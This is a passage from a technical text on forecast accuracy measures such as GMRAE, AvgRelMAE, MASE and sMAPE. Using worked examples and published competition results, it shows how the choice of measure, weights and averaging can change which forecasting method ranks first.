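The geometric mean of n ratios is the nth root of their product. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios and exponentiating the result gives the same value. The next table shows the errors of the drift forecast divided by those of the naive forecast on the example panel.

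| Region | Year 7 | Year 8 | Relative MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10/50 = 0.20 | 10/90 = 0.11 | 10/70 = 0.143 |
| B | 34/30 = 1.13 | 40/32 = 1.25 | 37/31 = 1.194 |
| C | 4/3 = 1.33 | 7/5 = 1.40 | 5.5/4 = 1.375 |

Drift has an MRAE of 0.90, a GMRAE of 0.62 and an AvgRelMAE of 0.617, so it beats the naive forecast on all three. But its average MASE is 1.07 times the naive forecast's, and its average sMAPE is 1.04 times the naive forecast's. Its OWA is therefore 1.05, which ranks it behind the naive forecast.

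### When the benchmark is exactly right

Armstrong and Collopy proposed the ratio of single errors as a simpler alternative to Theil's U2, an older measure that divides one RMSE by another. In their example, the forecast is 120, the naive forecast is 105 and the actual value is 115, so the ratio is 5/10 = 0.5. Dividing the two percentage errors gives the same result because the actual value cancels, so small actual values don't distort the ratio.

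Relative errors cause trouble when the benchmark's error is zero or close to zero. If a value repeats, the naive forecast is exactly right and the ratio is infinite, or undefined if the other method is also exactly right, as happened with M3 series N0472. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* points out that relative errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance, because the benchmark's error can come arbitrarily close to zero.

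Armstrong and Collopy dealt with this by Winsorizing the ratios, raising every ratio below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowering every ratio above 10 to 10. In their 90 yearly series, this changed 2.1% of the ratios for forecasts one year ahead and 2.4% for forecasts six years ahead. On a small panel, though, even one such ratio can determine the result.

Suppose region C had stayed at 55 in year 7. The naive error would be 0 and the drift error 1, so the ratio would be infinite. If the ratio is capped at 10, drift's GMRAE is 0.87 and drift ranks ahead of the naive forecast. Raising the cap to 100, which Shchur and colleagues use for the error ratios of whole forecasting tasks, increases the GMRAE to 1.28 and reverses the ranking. The relative MAE needs no cap in this case, because region C's naive MAE would be 2.5. Its drift MAE would be 4, giving a relative MAE of 1.6, and the AvgRelMAE would rise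 only from 0.62 to 0.65.

GMRAE can also disagree with MAE on a single series. Suppose one method misses by 1 and then by 20, while another misses by 6 both times. The first method has a lower geometric mean error (4.5 against 6) but a much higher MAE (10.5 against 6). GMRAE rewards an occasional near-perfect forecast more than most users of yearly statistics would want.

### Why the arithmetic mean misleads

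Suppose a method halves the benchmark's MAE in one region and doubles it in another. The ratios are 1/2 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25, so the method looks 25% worse than the benchmark. If the method and the benchmark swap roles, the ratios are 2 and 1/2, and the mean is again 1.25. Whichever one the analyst chooses as the benchmark, the other looks 25% worse.

The reason is that ratios can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. Halving the error lowers the ratio from 1 to 0.5, while doubling it raises the ratio from 1 to 2. The logarithms of 0.5 and 2 cancel, so the geometric mean of the two ratios is 1 whichever method is the benchmark. Fleming and Wallace made this argument about tests of computer speed in *How not to lie with statistics* (1986).

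Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, brought the argument to forecasting and presented the example of 1/2 and 2 as a fault of MASE. Their objection applies to anyone who takes an average MASE of 1.25 to mean that the method lost to the naive forecast. It doesn't apply when an analyst compares the average MASE of two methods, because the errors of both are divided by the same scales and there is no benchmark to swap.

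The geometric mean also has a drawback, since it measures errors as proportions rather than numbers of people. Armstrong and Collopy therefore consider relative errors unsuitable for most management decisions.

### AvgRelMAE step by step

Davydenko and Fildes proposed AvgRelMAE for comparing methods across many series. The calculation is as follows.

1. Choose a benchmark, such as the naive forecast.
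2. For each unit i, calculate the MAE of the method and of the benchmark over the same n(i) test forecasts, and divide the first by the second to get the relative MAE, r(i).
3. Take the logarithm of r(i) and multiply it by n(i).
4. Add up the results, divide by the total number of test forecasts, and exponentiate.

In one line:

AvgRelMAE = exp[ Σ n(i) × ln r(i) / Σ n(i) ]

In the example panel, every region has two test years, so the weights are equal. The logs of the relative MAEs are −1.946, 0.177 and 0.318. Their average is −0.484, and exp(−0.484) = 0.617. Forecasters often express this as an average improvement of 38%. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a set of forecasting tests for AI models, reports this kind of figure as a "skill score", which is 1 minus the geometric mean of the error ratios.

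If the logs contain outliers, Davydenko and Fildes recommend trimming. The analyst drops the highest and lowest 5% of the weighted logs and repeats step 4 with the remaining units. According to their later chapter, any level between 2% and 10% works reasonably well.

AvgRelMAE does not change when a region's data are rescaled, because both MAEs change by the same factor. It also does not depend directly on the training history. Adding an extra early figure for region C tripled that region's MASE scale and changed which model won the panel on MASE, but the AvgRelMAE would still be 0.617 because the forecasts and outcomes are the same.

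Changing the benchmark also leaves the ranking of methods unchanged. If the naive forecast is compared with drift, the AvgRelMAE is 1/0.617 = 1.62, so drift is still more accurate. With more methods, any two can be compared by taking the ratio of their AvgRelMAEs, which cancels the benchmark. Shchur and colleagues note that this holds only if no ratio hits a limit. Trimming can also change the ranking, because a different benchmark can change which units have the most extreme log ratios.

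### The test on 412 product series

Davydenko and Fildes tried the measure on data from a European maker of household and personal care products. For each of 412 products, software predicted the next month's sales, and experts could then adjust the forecast. The data run from March 2004 to July 2007 and contain 6,882 forecasts, of which the experts changed 4,779. The next table compares the changed forecasts with the software's originals.

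| Measure | Software forecast | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.9% | 56.9% |
| MdAPE | 25.0% | 20.0% |
| MASE | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| GMRAE | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AvgRelMAE | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The experts' adjustments made the forecasts considerably worse as measured by MAPE, but 10% better as measured by AvgRelMAE. Most of this disagreement comes from upward adjustments, which raised MAPE from 38.9% to 61.5% but improved AvgRelMAE by 4%. Upward adjustments tended to reduce errors in months with high sales and increase them in months with low sales. MAPE divides each error by actual sales, so it gave more weight to the months in which the adjustments did harm.

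The test is good evidence that the choice of measure can reverse a practical conclusion, in this case whether to let experts adjust forecasts. It is weaker evidence for AvgRelMAE itself, because MASE also favoured the adjusted forecasts and the test had no outside standard, such as the cost of excess stock, to show which measure was right. The test also used monthly sales forecasts made one month ahead, with an average of about 12 adjusted forecasts per product, whereas an annual panel may have only a few regions and two test years for each.

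### Why AvgRelMAE and MASE disagree on the example panel

Dividing one panel average by another also gives an average of the relative MAEs, but with unequal weights. For MASE:

Ratio of average MASEs = Σ w(i) × r(i), where w(i) is unit i's share of the benchmark's total MASE

Region A, where drift does very well, has only 19% of the weight. The same formula works for the pooled MAE, with each region's share of the benchmark's total absolute error as its weight.

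| Average of the relative MAEs | Weight of A | Weight of B | Weight of C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of pooled MAEs | 67% | 30% | 4% | 0.50 |
| Ratio of average MASEs | 19% | 36% | 45% | 1.07 |
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.90 |
| AvgRelMAE (geometric mean, equal weights) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.62 |

Replacing the MASE weights with equal ones lowers the ratio from 1.07 to 0.90, which is enough to put drift ahead. Switching to the geometric mean then lowers it to 0.62, because the geometric mean gives more weight to drift's 86% reduction in region A's error.

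Although the regions have equal weights, one region again determines the result, this time because drift improves so much on the naive forecast in region A. The log for region A is −1.95, while the other two logs add up to only +0.50. Without region A, the AvgRelMAE is 1.28 and the naive forecast wins.

### What goes wrong on a short panel

Davydenko and Fildes defined AvgRelMAE for forecasts at one fixed horizon. With a single forecast origin, each region has only one error at each horizon, so its MAE is just the absolute value of that error. AvgRelMAE is then the same as GMRAE and has the same problems with repeated values and near-perfect forecasts. The two measures differ in the example panel only because AvgRelMAE is calculated there from the combined errors for one and two years ahead.

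Armstrong and Collopy measured the drawback of combining horizons on yearly data. They divided a method's total absolute error over six years by the naive forecast's total, a ratio also known as the relative MAE, and took the geometric mean across series. Combining the years cut the share of extreme ratios to 0.3%. They then checked how well rankings from groups of 18 series matched those from all 90.

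| Ratio used in the groups of 18 | Match with the full one-year ranking | Match with the full six-year ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Single year | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Total over six years | 0.69 | 0.91 |

The six-year total was therefore a poor guide to accuracy one year ahead, presumably because the later years have larger errors and dominate the sum. Forecasters who care about next year need several forecast origins so they can calculate a separate relative MAE for one-year-ahead forecasts.

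Having few test forecasts can also bias the logs if the two methods' errors have distributions of different shapes, for example if one method is usually very close but occasionally far off. Davydenko and Fildes call this bias negligible with more than four test forecasts per series in the 2013 paper, and with more than five in the later chapter. In their example with only one test forecast, one method has normally distributed errors and the other has errors with the same variance but heavier tails (a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom). The expected GMRAE is about 0.69 in favour of the heavy-tailed method, while the ratio of the expected absolute errors is 0.80. Adding more regions would not remove this bias, because it affects each region in the same way.

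A near-zero MAE in one region can dominate the average of the logs. If drift had missed by an average of 0.1 people in region A instead of 10, the AvgRelMAE would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.13, although the difference is trivial for a region of more than a thousand people. An MAE of exactly zero there would have made the AvgRelMAE zero.

Trimming offers little protection. The rule drops 5% of the units from each end, rounded down, so it drops none when there are fewer than 20. With three regions, dropping one from each end would leave only region B, where the relative MAE is 1.194 and the naive forecast is more accurate.

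Chen and colleagues propose an alternative, the unscaled mean bounded relative absolute error (UMBRAE). They divide each of the method's absolute errors by the sum of that error and the benchmark's absolute error, so every term lies between 0 and 1, and take the mean, m. UMBRAE is m/(1 − m), which again equals 1 if the two methods are equally good. On the example panel, it is 0.72 for drift. If drift had missed by only 0.1 people in region A in both years, UMBRAE would fall to 0.60, a much smaller change than in the AvgRelMAE. Swapping the two forecasts gives the reciprocal, so two methods cannot each look worse than the other. However, UMBRAE is harder to explain because it no longer measures a change in MAE.

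### Medians, wins and ranks

Armstrong and Collopy recommended the median relative error when only a few series are available. When they compared rankings from groups of 18 yearly series, the average correlation one year ahead was 0.79 for the median and 0.81 for GMRAE, about as high as for the share of wins. Forecasting competitions usually include more than 18 series, but many panels have fewer.

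On the example panel, the median relative MAE is region B's 1.194, so the naive forecast wins. With any odd number of regions, the median is a single region's result, and it is below 1 exactly when the method beats the naive forecast in more than half of the regions. The median therefore gives the same winner as counting the regions where each forecast does better, but it also roughly indicates the size of the gain.

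The share of units improved is easier to explain and immune to outliers. Drift improves on the naive forecast in one region out of three. However, the share gives a tiny improvement the same weight as a huge one. In Armstrong and Collopy's yearly data, the method rankings from this share were stable, but one year ahead their correlation with a consensus of six measures was only 0.64, against 0.96 for the median relative error.

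Ties also complicate the count. In the product data, the adjustments improved 57% of the forecasts that the experts changed but only 40% of all forecasts, which looks like a failure. Shchur and colleagues count a tie as half a win, so including the unchanged forecasts as ties would give about 55%.

With more than two methods, analysts often report each method's average rank or its average win rate, the share of comparisons with other methods that it wins. *Chronos-2* (2026), which introduces an AI forecasting model, notes that the two are mathematically equivalent. Both depend on which other methods are included. On the example panel, the naive forecast has an average rank of 1.33 and drift 1.67. Two further methods, which extrapolate 1.5 times and twice the average past change, both do worse than drift in every region but beat the naive forecast in region A. Adding them worsens the naive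 forecast's average rank to 2.00 and leaves drift's at 1.67, so drift moves ahead. The AvgRelMAE between naive and drift does not change.

For a small panel, the full list of relative MAEs is more informative than any of these summaries. Here they are 0.14, 1.19 and 1.38, so drift did far better than the benchmark in one region and somewhat worse in two.

### Choosing a benchmark for yearly data with a trend

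The naive forecast is easy to beat when a series grows steadily, so almost any method with a trend gets a ratio well below 1. Chen and colleagues recommend a competitive benchmark, because otherwise every method looks good. For growing yearly series, this suggests using the drift forecast or a forecast that adds half of the average past change.

But an accurate benchmark can be a poor divisor because its error may be close to zero. If region A had grown by exactly 40 in both test years, drift would have had an MAE of zero, and no method could have had a finite relative MAE against it. The naive forecast would have missed by 40 and 80, giving an MAE of 60. Since the ranking doesn't depend on the benchmark, a forecaster can divide by the naive MAE and include drift among the methods being compared.

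On the example panel, the half-trend forecast has an AvgRelMAE of 0.91 against the naive forecast, which suggests a modest success. Drift has an AvgRelMAE of 0.617 against the same benchmark. Dividing 0.91 by 0.617 gives 1.47, so the half-trend forecast's errors are on average 47% larger than drift's. Reporting only the 0.91 would omit the comparison with drift, the more demanding benchmark.

The naive forecast also has an MAE of zero if a region stays at its last training value throughout the test period. As with a zero scale in MASE, it is best to exclude that region and report its MAEs separately.

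### Weights by unit, by observation or by size

Equal weights for all units describe the average proportional change in a region's error. That suits a comparison in which every region matters equally.

Weighting each unit by its number of test forecasts gives the change in error for an average forecast. Davydenko and Fildes use these weights, partly because a relative MAE based on more test forecasts is more reliable. When all units have the same test years, the weights are equal. But if region C had 12 test years and the others had two, with the same relative MAEs as before, region C would have three-quarters of the weight. The AvgRelMAE would then be 1.02 instead of 0.62, and the naive forecast would rank first because of one region's longer record.

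Weighting regions by size is appropriate if each resident should count equally. With the year 6 values as weights, region A gets 93% of the total weight, and the AvgRelMAE is 0.17. This is still an average of proportional changes, so it does not show how much the forecasts reduced the total error in people. The ratio of pooled MAEs shows this, and it is 0.50. Forecasters should take size weights from the training years, since weights from the test years would depend on the outcomes.

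The choice of weights can matter even in very large data sets. OWA averages over all the M4 series, so the monthly and yearly series, 71% of the total, dominate the result. Mallona (2026), in *M4 forecasting competition*, rescored the top 25 methods with equal weights for the six data frequencies, from yearly to hourly. Smyl's winning method fell to third place, and an entry by Pawlikowski came first. Leaving out the hourly data, which has only a few hundred series, moved one method by 13 places. Mallona also combined sMAPE and MASE differently from OWA, so the weights may not explain the whole change at the top.

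## How the choice of measure changed the ranking in annual studies

The best method in the invented panel changes so easily with the measure because the three regions have little in common. Real collections of yearly series are less extreme. In the tourism, M3 and M4 data, averaged over all the test years, the same simple method ranks first or almost first on every measure that adjusts for the size of the series. Lower-ranked methods can move several places from one measure to another, and a different method sometimes ranks first on measures in original units.

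### The yearly tourism series

Athanasopoulos and colleagues used both MAPE and MASE in their competition. The Tcomp documentation applies both measures to four standard methods on the 518 yearly series. The methods are the naive forecast, Theta, ETS (which automatically chooses among exponential smoothing models) and ARIMA (which predicts each value from past values and past errors). The next table leaves out ARIMA, which came last on both measures at every horizon.

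| Years ahead | Naive, MAPE | Theta, MAPE | ETS, MAPE | Naive, MASE | Theta, MASE | ETS, MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.47 | 22.70 | 23.02 | 1.58 | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 20.80 | 20.95 | 21.81 | 2.51 | 2.34 | 2.53 |
| 3 | 24.12 | 22.99 | 25.33 | 3.54 | 3.15 | 3.49 |
| 4 | 28.05 | 26.66 | 29.53 | 4.40 | 3.87 | 4.35 |
| Average of 1 to 4 | 23.61 | 23.33 | 24.92 | 3.01 | 2.73 | 3.00 |

The naive forecast has the lowest MAPE one and two years ahead, while Theta has the lowest MASE. From the third year on, Theta leads on both. One year ahead, the naive forecast's MAPE is 5% below Theta's, while Theta's MASE is about 1% below the naive forecast's. Two years ahead, the naive forecast leads by less than 1% on MAPE and trails by 7% on MASE.

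A likely reason is that Theta includes half of a fitted trend, so it forecasts higher than the naive method on a growing series, and MAPE penalises forecasts that are too high more heavily than those that are too low. After three or four years of growth, the naive forecast is so far below the actual values that Theta beats it on MAPE too. This explanation fits the numbers, but confirming it would require the signed errors of each series.

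ETS and the naive forecast also change places, though less obviously. The naive forecast has the lower MAPE in all four years. By MASE, it is ahead in the first two years and behind in the last two, and over the four years the methods almost tie, at 3.007 for the naive forecast and 3.000 for ETS. *Forecasting with time series imaging* (2019) gives the same scores to three decimals. This result arises partly because errors grow faster with the horizon under MASE. The fourth year accounts for 37% of the naive forecast's total MASE but 30% of its total MAPE, while the first year accounts for 13% of its total MASE and 23% of its total MAPE. Someone who needs next year's figure should therefore not choose between these two methods by their four-year MASE.

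The competition's best-known finding on yearly data is that naive forecasts are hard to beat. *Zero-shot Forecasting by Simulation Alone* (2026) attributes this to the large share of irregular series, since 36% of all the tourism series are erratic or intermittent. In the Tcomp results, Theta's improvement over the naive forecast depends on the measure. Over the four years, it is 1% by MAPE and 9% by MASE.

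Such comparisons are unreliable when the scores come from different tables. In an answer on the statistics forum Cross Validated, Kolassa says that entrants to a follow-up contest had to beat a yearly MASE of 2.28, apparently the score of the best standard method in the 2011 article. Tcomp also covers standard methods on the same 518 series, but its best score is 2.73. A third calculation, discussed below, gives Theta a MASE of 3.02. The differences between these calculations are larger than most differences between methods within any one of them.

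The follow-up contest used MASE. *Winning methods for forecasting tourism time series* (Baker and Howard, 2011) reports that its winning entry had the smallest MASE on the yearly series. *N-BEATS* (2019), which introduced a neural network for forecasting, later compared its results with the contest entries by MAPE and reported the best performance at every data frequency. Contestants who knew that entries would be judged by MASE had no reason to minimise MAPE, so the later comparison put them at the kind of disadvantage Gneiting described.

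### Five methods on three yearly collections

The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) lets readers compare measures on the tourism, M3 and M4 series with the same software. It scores simple exponential smoothing, Theta, ETS, ARIMA and a pooled regression, which fits one linear equation to all the series in a collection and predicts each value from the ones before it. Every method forecasts once from a fixed origin, four years ahead for tourism and six for M3 and M4. The table gives each method's mean score over the series, with the best in each row in bold.

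| Data | Measure | Simple smoothing | Theta | ETS | ARIMA | Pooled regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tourism (518) | MASE | 3.25 | **3.02** | 3.40 | 3.78 | 3.52 |
| | sMAPE | 34.1 | **32.0** | 36.6 | 33.4 | 46.9 |
| | MAE | 95,579 | 90,654 | 94,819 | 95,033 | **82,683** |
| M3 (645) | MASE | 3.17 | **2.77** | 2.86 | 3.42 | 3.22 |
| | sMAPE | 17.8 | **16.8** | 17.0 | 18.8 | 17.1 |
| | MAE | 1,022 | **957** | 1,031 | 1,416 | 1,018 |
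| M4 (23,000) | MASE | 3.98 | **3.38** | 3.44 | 3.88 | 3.63 |
| | sMAPE | 16.40 | 14.56 | 15.36 | 16.03 | **14.53** |
| | MAE | 1,009 | 891 | 921 | 1,067 | **876** |

The M3 ranking changes least with the choice of measure. Theta is first and ARIMA last on MASE, sMAPE, MAE and RMSE. The pooled regression and simple smoothing swap places between MASE and sMAPE. ETS is second on both of those measures but fourth on MAE, where second and fourth place differ by only 1.3%.

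On the M4 data, Theta beats the pooled regression by 7% on MASE, but the regression leads by 0.03 points, or 0.2%, on sMAPE. Given how the two measures weight series, most of the regression's deficit on MASE must come from smooth series, whose past changes are small compared with their level. A reader who saw only the sMAPE results would reasonably call the two methods equal and miss Theta's clear lead on MASE.

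The rankings change much more in the tourism data. The pooled regression is first on MAE, fourth on MASE and last on sMAPE, where its score is almost 50% higher than Theta's. ARIMA is last on MASE but second on sMAPE, and simple smoothing is second on MASE but last on MAE. Theta is again the exception, ranking first on MASE and sMAPE and second on MAE.

The medians explain most of the apparent contradiction in the regression's results. Its median sMAPE is 16.9, almost the same as Theta's 16.8, so it forecast the typical series well and must have failed badly on a minority. The sMAPE of a series cannot exceed 200, so for the regression's mean to be 15 points higher than Theta's, it must have done worse than Theta on at least 39 of the 518 series. These failures hardly affect its mean MAE, so they must be mostly in series with small values.

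The regression ranks first on mean MAE because of its results on the largest series. The methods' mean MAE is around 20 times their median MAE, so a few very large series account for most of the total. On median MAE, the regression ranks fourth of five. It might still suit a national tourist board that cares about total visitor numbers, but it is a poor choice for a small destination.

RMSE gives the same ranking of the five methods as MAE on the tourism and M4 data and reverses only one pair on M3. On these collections, the choice between absolute and squared errors therefore affects the ranking much less than the choice between original units and a measure that adjusts for size. In *Continuous Horizon Forecasting*, Wolff, Zackrone and colleagues (2026) describe a neural forecasting strategy as competitive by RMSE on 16 competition data sets. But in the Monash results for yearly data, a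 method with a good RMSE could rank first on MASE, as Theta did on M3, or fourth, as the regression did on tourism.

In the Monash archive, Theta has the lowest mean MASE on all three yearly collections, although the archive's summary describes it as the second-worst method across 20 data sets, which range from yearly to hourly. For a yearly panel, using yearly results instead of an overall ranking can matter more than choosing between MASE and sMAPE.

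### Means and medians can disagree more than measures do

On the M3 data, Theta stays in first place when the error measure changes, but ETS moves ahead when the median over series replaces the mean.

| M3 yearly, MASE | Simple smoothing | Theta | ETS | ARIMA | Pooled regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over series | 3.17 | 2.77 | 2.86 | 3.42 | 3.22 |
| Median over series | 2.26 | 1.99 | 1.91 | 2.00 | 2.27 |

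ETS also has a slightly lower median sMAPE than Theta (11.52 against 11.54) and a lower median MAE (641 against 660), although Theta still has the lower median RMSE. ARIMA moves even further, from last place to third, less than 1% behind Theta. ARIMA must have some very large scores on the M3 series, because its mean is 1.7 times its median, compared with 1.4 for Theta. Automatic ARIMA selects a model and estimates several coefficients, and with a few dozen observations it will sometimes fit a trend that does not continue.

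On the same forecasts of the tourism series, the pooled regression ranks first by median MASE (2.356, against 2.360 for Theta), fourth by mean MASE and last by mean sMAPE.

Both summaries are valid. The median describes an ordinary series and is little affected by a few very large errors, while the mean includes them. A ministry with one region cannot know beforehand whether its series is one of the difficult ones, so it has good reason to look at the mean. If it can inspect a forecast and reject an absurd one before publication, the median is more relevant.

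Kolassa suggests checking a puzzlingly high MASE by looking at the ten or twenty series with the worst scores. A panel of ten regions is small enough to look at every series.

### Evidence that the measure makes little difference

Over all 3,003 series of the M3 competition, including the quarterly and monthly ones, changing the measure mostly reorders methods that rank next to each other. The next table gives recalculated scores for the competition forecasts from the Theta method and the main commercial programs.

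| Entry | MAPE | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | 17.42 | 12.76 | 1.39 |
| ForecastX | 17.35 | 13.09 | 1.42 |
| ForecastPro | 18.00 | 13.06 | 1.47 |
| Autobox 2 | 18.23 | 13.82 | 1.51 |
| B-J automatic | 19.13 | 13.72 | 1.54 |
| Autobox 3 | 19.31 | 15.46 | 1.57 |
| Autobox 1 | 20.36 | 15.20 | 1.69 |

ForecastX ranks first by MAPE, and Theta ranks first by MASE and sMAPE. ForecastX's lead on MAPE is 0.4%, which is too small to matter much. Of the 21 pairs that the seven entries form, MAPE and MASE rank only one differently, MASE and sMAPE three, and MAPE and sMAPE four. Two percentage errors can therefore agree less with each other than with a scaled error. Every reversal involves entries next to each other in the table, and no entry moves more than two places.

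The small differences in average ranks that Koutsandreas and colleagues found support the same conclusion. Some of this agreement may be automatic, because MAE, MASE and relative MAE rank methods identically within a single series. Ranking methods series by series and then averaging the ranks therefore gives the same result with all three. Squared errors and percentage errors can still produce different rankings, but averaging ranks removes the unequal weighting of series, which was the main source of conflict in the tourism data.

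The Koutsandreas result therefore supports only the conclusion that the error formula has little influence when every series counts equally and the margin between models is ignored. The formula matters more in the Monash results, which average the errors themselves, so that one series can outweigh dozens of others. Published studies of small panels usually average errors too, so the Monash results are the closer parallel.

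### Pre-trained forecasting models

Pre-trained models learn from a very large number of series and then forecast new ones without further fitting. Ebrahim and El-Kotory tested one of them, Google's TimesFM-3, soon after its release in August 2026. They simulated 7,200 series from nine known processes, so the model could not have seen the data, and compared it with five classical methods: a seasonal naive forecast, Theta, automatic ETS, automatic ARIMA and a combination of the last three. The series had 24, 48, 96 or 200 observations, and each method forecast the next 12. The two seasonal processes had a period of 12, like monthly data, and none of the series represented annual data.

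The study reports that, for one seasonal process, the seasonal naive forecast ranks first by MAPE, while automatic ARIMA ranks first by MASE on all but the shortest series. Ebrahim and El-Kotory attribute this difference to the way MAPE treats forecasts that are too high and too low. But their MAPE table gives one figure per process, which appears to cover all four series lengths, while their MASE table gives a separate figure for each length. When the MASE scores are averaged over the lengths, the seasonal naive forecast ranks first on both measures.

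| Method | MAPE | MASE, 24 obs. | MASE, 48 obs. | MASE, 96 obs. | MASE, 200 obs. | MASE, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 2.36 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.80 | 1.32 | 1.30 | 1.12 | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 2.86 | 2.28 | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.27 |

ARIMA is best with 48 or more observations, but with 24 its error is more than twice that of the seasonal naive forecast, and that one result largely determines its average error. The other three methods also rank in the same order on both measures. The apparent effect of the measure therefore comes from which series were averaged, not from the measure itself. Comparing any two tables that cover different years, horizons or regions can lead to the same mistake.

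In the same calculation for the other processes, MAPE and average MASE mostly agree. MAPE is undefined for one process, which produces zeros. On six of the remaining eight, the two measures rank all six methods identically. On the other seasonal process, the methods in third and fourth place swap.

The last of the eight is most like yearly data: it has no seasonality and wanders around an upward drift. Its top three methods appear in reverse order under the two measures. By MAPE, TimesFM-3 is first (9.21), Theta second (9.28) and the combination third (9.39). By average MASE, the combination is first (4.26), followed by Theta and TimesFM-3, both at about 4.31. The gaps between first and third place, 2% by MAPE and 1% by MASE, are small enough to be chance.

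This close agreement was expected because nearly all the simulated series have a level of about 100, and series from the same process behave similarly. Dividing errors by the level or by past changes therefore gives the series similar weights. The measures may agree less closely in a panel where one region has a thousand people and another has ten.

By contrast, the measures disagree sharply on the process with zeros, where about 70% of the values are zero, as they might be in counts of a rare disease by district. Among the six methods, TimesFM-3 is first on MASE, fifth on RMSSE and last on sMAPE, at every length. Its standard forecast is a median, which is close to zero on such data, so it does well on absolute errors and badly on squared ones. When Ebrahim and El-Kotory used the mean of its predicted quantiles instead, its RMSSE fell from 0.77–0.81 to 0.69–0.76, level with the best specialised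 methods, but its MASE rose to about the level of the classical methods. Always forecasting zero gave a lower MASE than TimesFM-3 at every length.

The study also includes 1,000 real monthly series from M4. Pre-trained models, classical methods and ten leading competition entries forecast the official 18-month test period.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| FFORMA (second in M4) | 7.82 | 0.889 |
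| Pawlikowski and colleagues (third in M4) | 7.95 | 0.912 |
| Smyl (first in M4) | 7.98 | 0.907 |
| TimesFM-3 | 8.05 | 0.929 |
| Chronos-2 | 8.11 | 0.917 |
| Theta | 8.59 | 1.006 |
| Seasonal naive | 10.39 | 1.306 |

FFORMA, which uses the features of each series to weight a combination of methods, is first on both measures, and the seasonal naive forecast is last on both. Pawlikowski's and Smyl's entries swap places, as do the pre-trained models TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2. The gap within each pair is at most 1.3% on either measure. Both pre-trained models beat Theta on both measures, but which of the two is more accurate depends on the measure.

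On 101 monthly US economic series, the gap between TimesFM-3 and automatic ARIMA also depends on whether the mean or the median is used. TimesFM-3's mean MASE is 12% higher than automatic ARIMA's (0.607 against 0.540), but its median is only 4% higher (0.426 against 0.411). On a few series, TimesFM-3 extended a recent movement, such as the interest-rate cuts of 2024, far beyond what followed. Any method that extrapolates can make the same error on yearly series with a shock just before the forecast origin.

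### When to expect a change of rank

The three yearly collections in the Monash archive suggest which data make rankings likely to change with the measure. The table shows how many of the ten possible pairs of five methods change order when one measure replaces another. It also shows the ratio of the mean to the median of Theta's errors, which indicates how unevenly they are spread over the series.

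| | Tourism | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theta's MAE, mean divided by median | 22 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Theta's sMAPE, mean divided by median | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Pairs that change order, MASE to sMAPE | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Pairs that change order, MASE to MAE | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Pairs that change order, sMAPE to MAE | 6 | 2 | 1 |

The tourism series have the most uneven errors and the most reversals in every comparison. From M3 to M4 to tourism, the sMAPE scores become more uneven and the number of reversals between MASE and sMAPE rises. Three collections are far too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because measures differ in how much weight they give each series, and those weights matter little if a method does about equally well on every series.

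Methods with similar MASE scores are more likely to change order under sMAPE than methods far apart, but a wide gap doesn't rule out a change. Of the 30 pairs of methods in the three collections, 15 are within 10% of each other on MASE, and four of these change order under sMAPE. Two of the 15 pairs with a wider gap also change order. Both involve ARIMA on the tourism data, where it is 16% worse than simple smoothing on MASE but better on sMAPE. The pairs share methods and series, so these counts are only a rough guide.

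Theta's mean score was never more than 12% above the best one on any of the three collections, whether by MASE, sMAPE, MAE or RMSE. The largest gap from the best score was 17% for ETS, 19% for simple smoothing, 47% for the pooled regression and 50% for ARIMA. The regression had the best MAE and the worst sMAPE on the same tourism data. Theta's record suggests that a method is more likely to keep its rank when a new measure weights the series differently if its advantage is spread over many series rather than a few.

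For panels of regional populations, MAPE and sMAPE will usually rank the models the same way, but MASE may rank them differently if some regions have had much steadier populations than others. Dividing each region's MASE scale by its population and comparing the results across regions shows whether this is likely.

On small panels, it is worth calculating the ratio of mean to median for more than one measure. In the example panel, the naive forecast's MAE has a mean of 35 across the regions and a median of 31, and the ratio of 1.1 does not reveal a problem. Its MAPE has a mean of 121% and a median of 7.9%, a ratio of 15, and region B is the obvious cause.

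## Few years and few units: is the difference more than chance?

Many of the gaps between methods in the competition results are only 1% or 2%, and those are averages over hundreds of series. On a panel of three regions and two test years, a much larger gap can be due to chance in which years were tested. How far a forecaster can rule this out depends on the design of the test, the number of years and how similarly the regions behave.

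### One split or several forecast origins

Even with 645 series, the choice of test years can change the result of a close comparison. Castle and colleagues compared two simple methods on the yearly M3 data. Theta.log applies the Theta method to the logarithms of most series. THIMA.log extends the last value by half the average past growth and corrects for the latest error. They first held back the last six years of each series for testing. They then dropped the final year and held back the six years before it, so five of the six test years stayed the same.

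| Method | sMAPE, all data | sMAPE, last year dropped | MASE, all data | MASE, last year dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta.log | 16.00 | 15.91 | 2.68 | 2.64 |
| THIMA.log | 16.10 | 15.61 | 2.68 | 2.57 |
| Theta | 16.72 | 17.07 | 2.77 | 2.87 |

Theta.log is 0.6% better than THIMA.log on sMAPE with all the data but 1.9% worse without the last year. The original Theta method ranks last in both cases, at least 3% behind the best method on either measure, so removing that year does not reverse the larger gap.

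Adding more series doesn't necessarily make average errors more stable from year to year. Castle and colleagues found that average one-year errors varied about as much between test years in M4, which has 23,000 yearly series, as in the smaller M3. If the series were independent, the M4 averages should have varied only about a sixth as much. The results were much more stable on 10,000 independent simulated series. The real series probably share good and bad years, and averaging across series cannot remove that shared variation.

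A rolling origin tests forecasts on more years. In the example panel, a forecaster can make one-year-ahead forecasts from years 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which gives five errors per region. The next table compares the MAEs of these forecasts with those from the single origin in year 6, which cover one and two years ahead.

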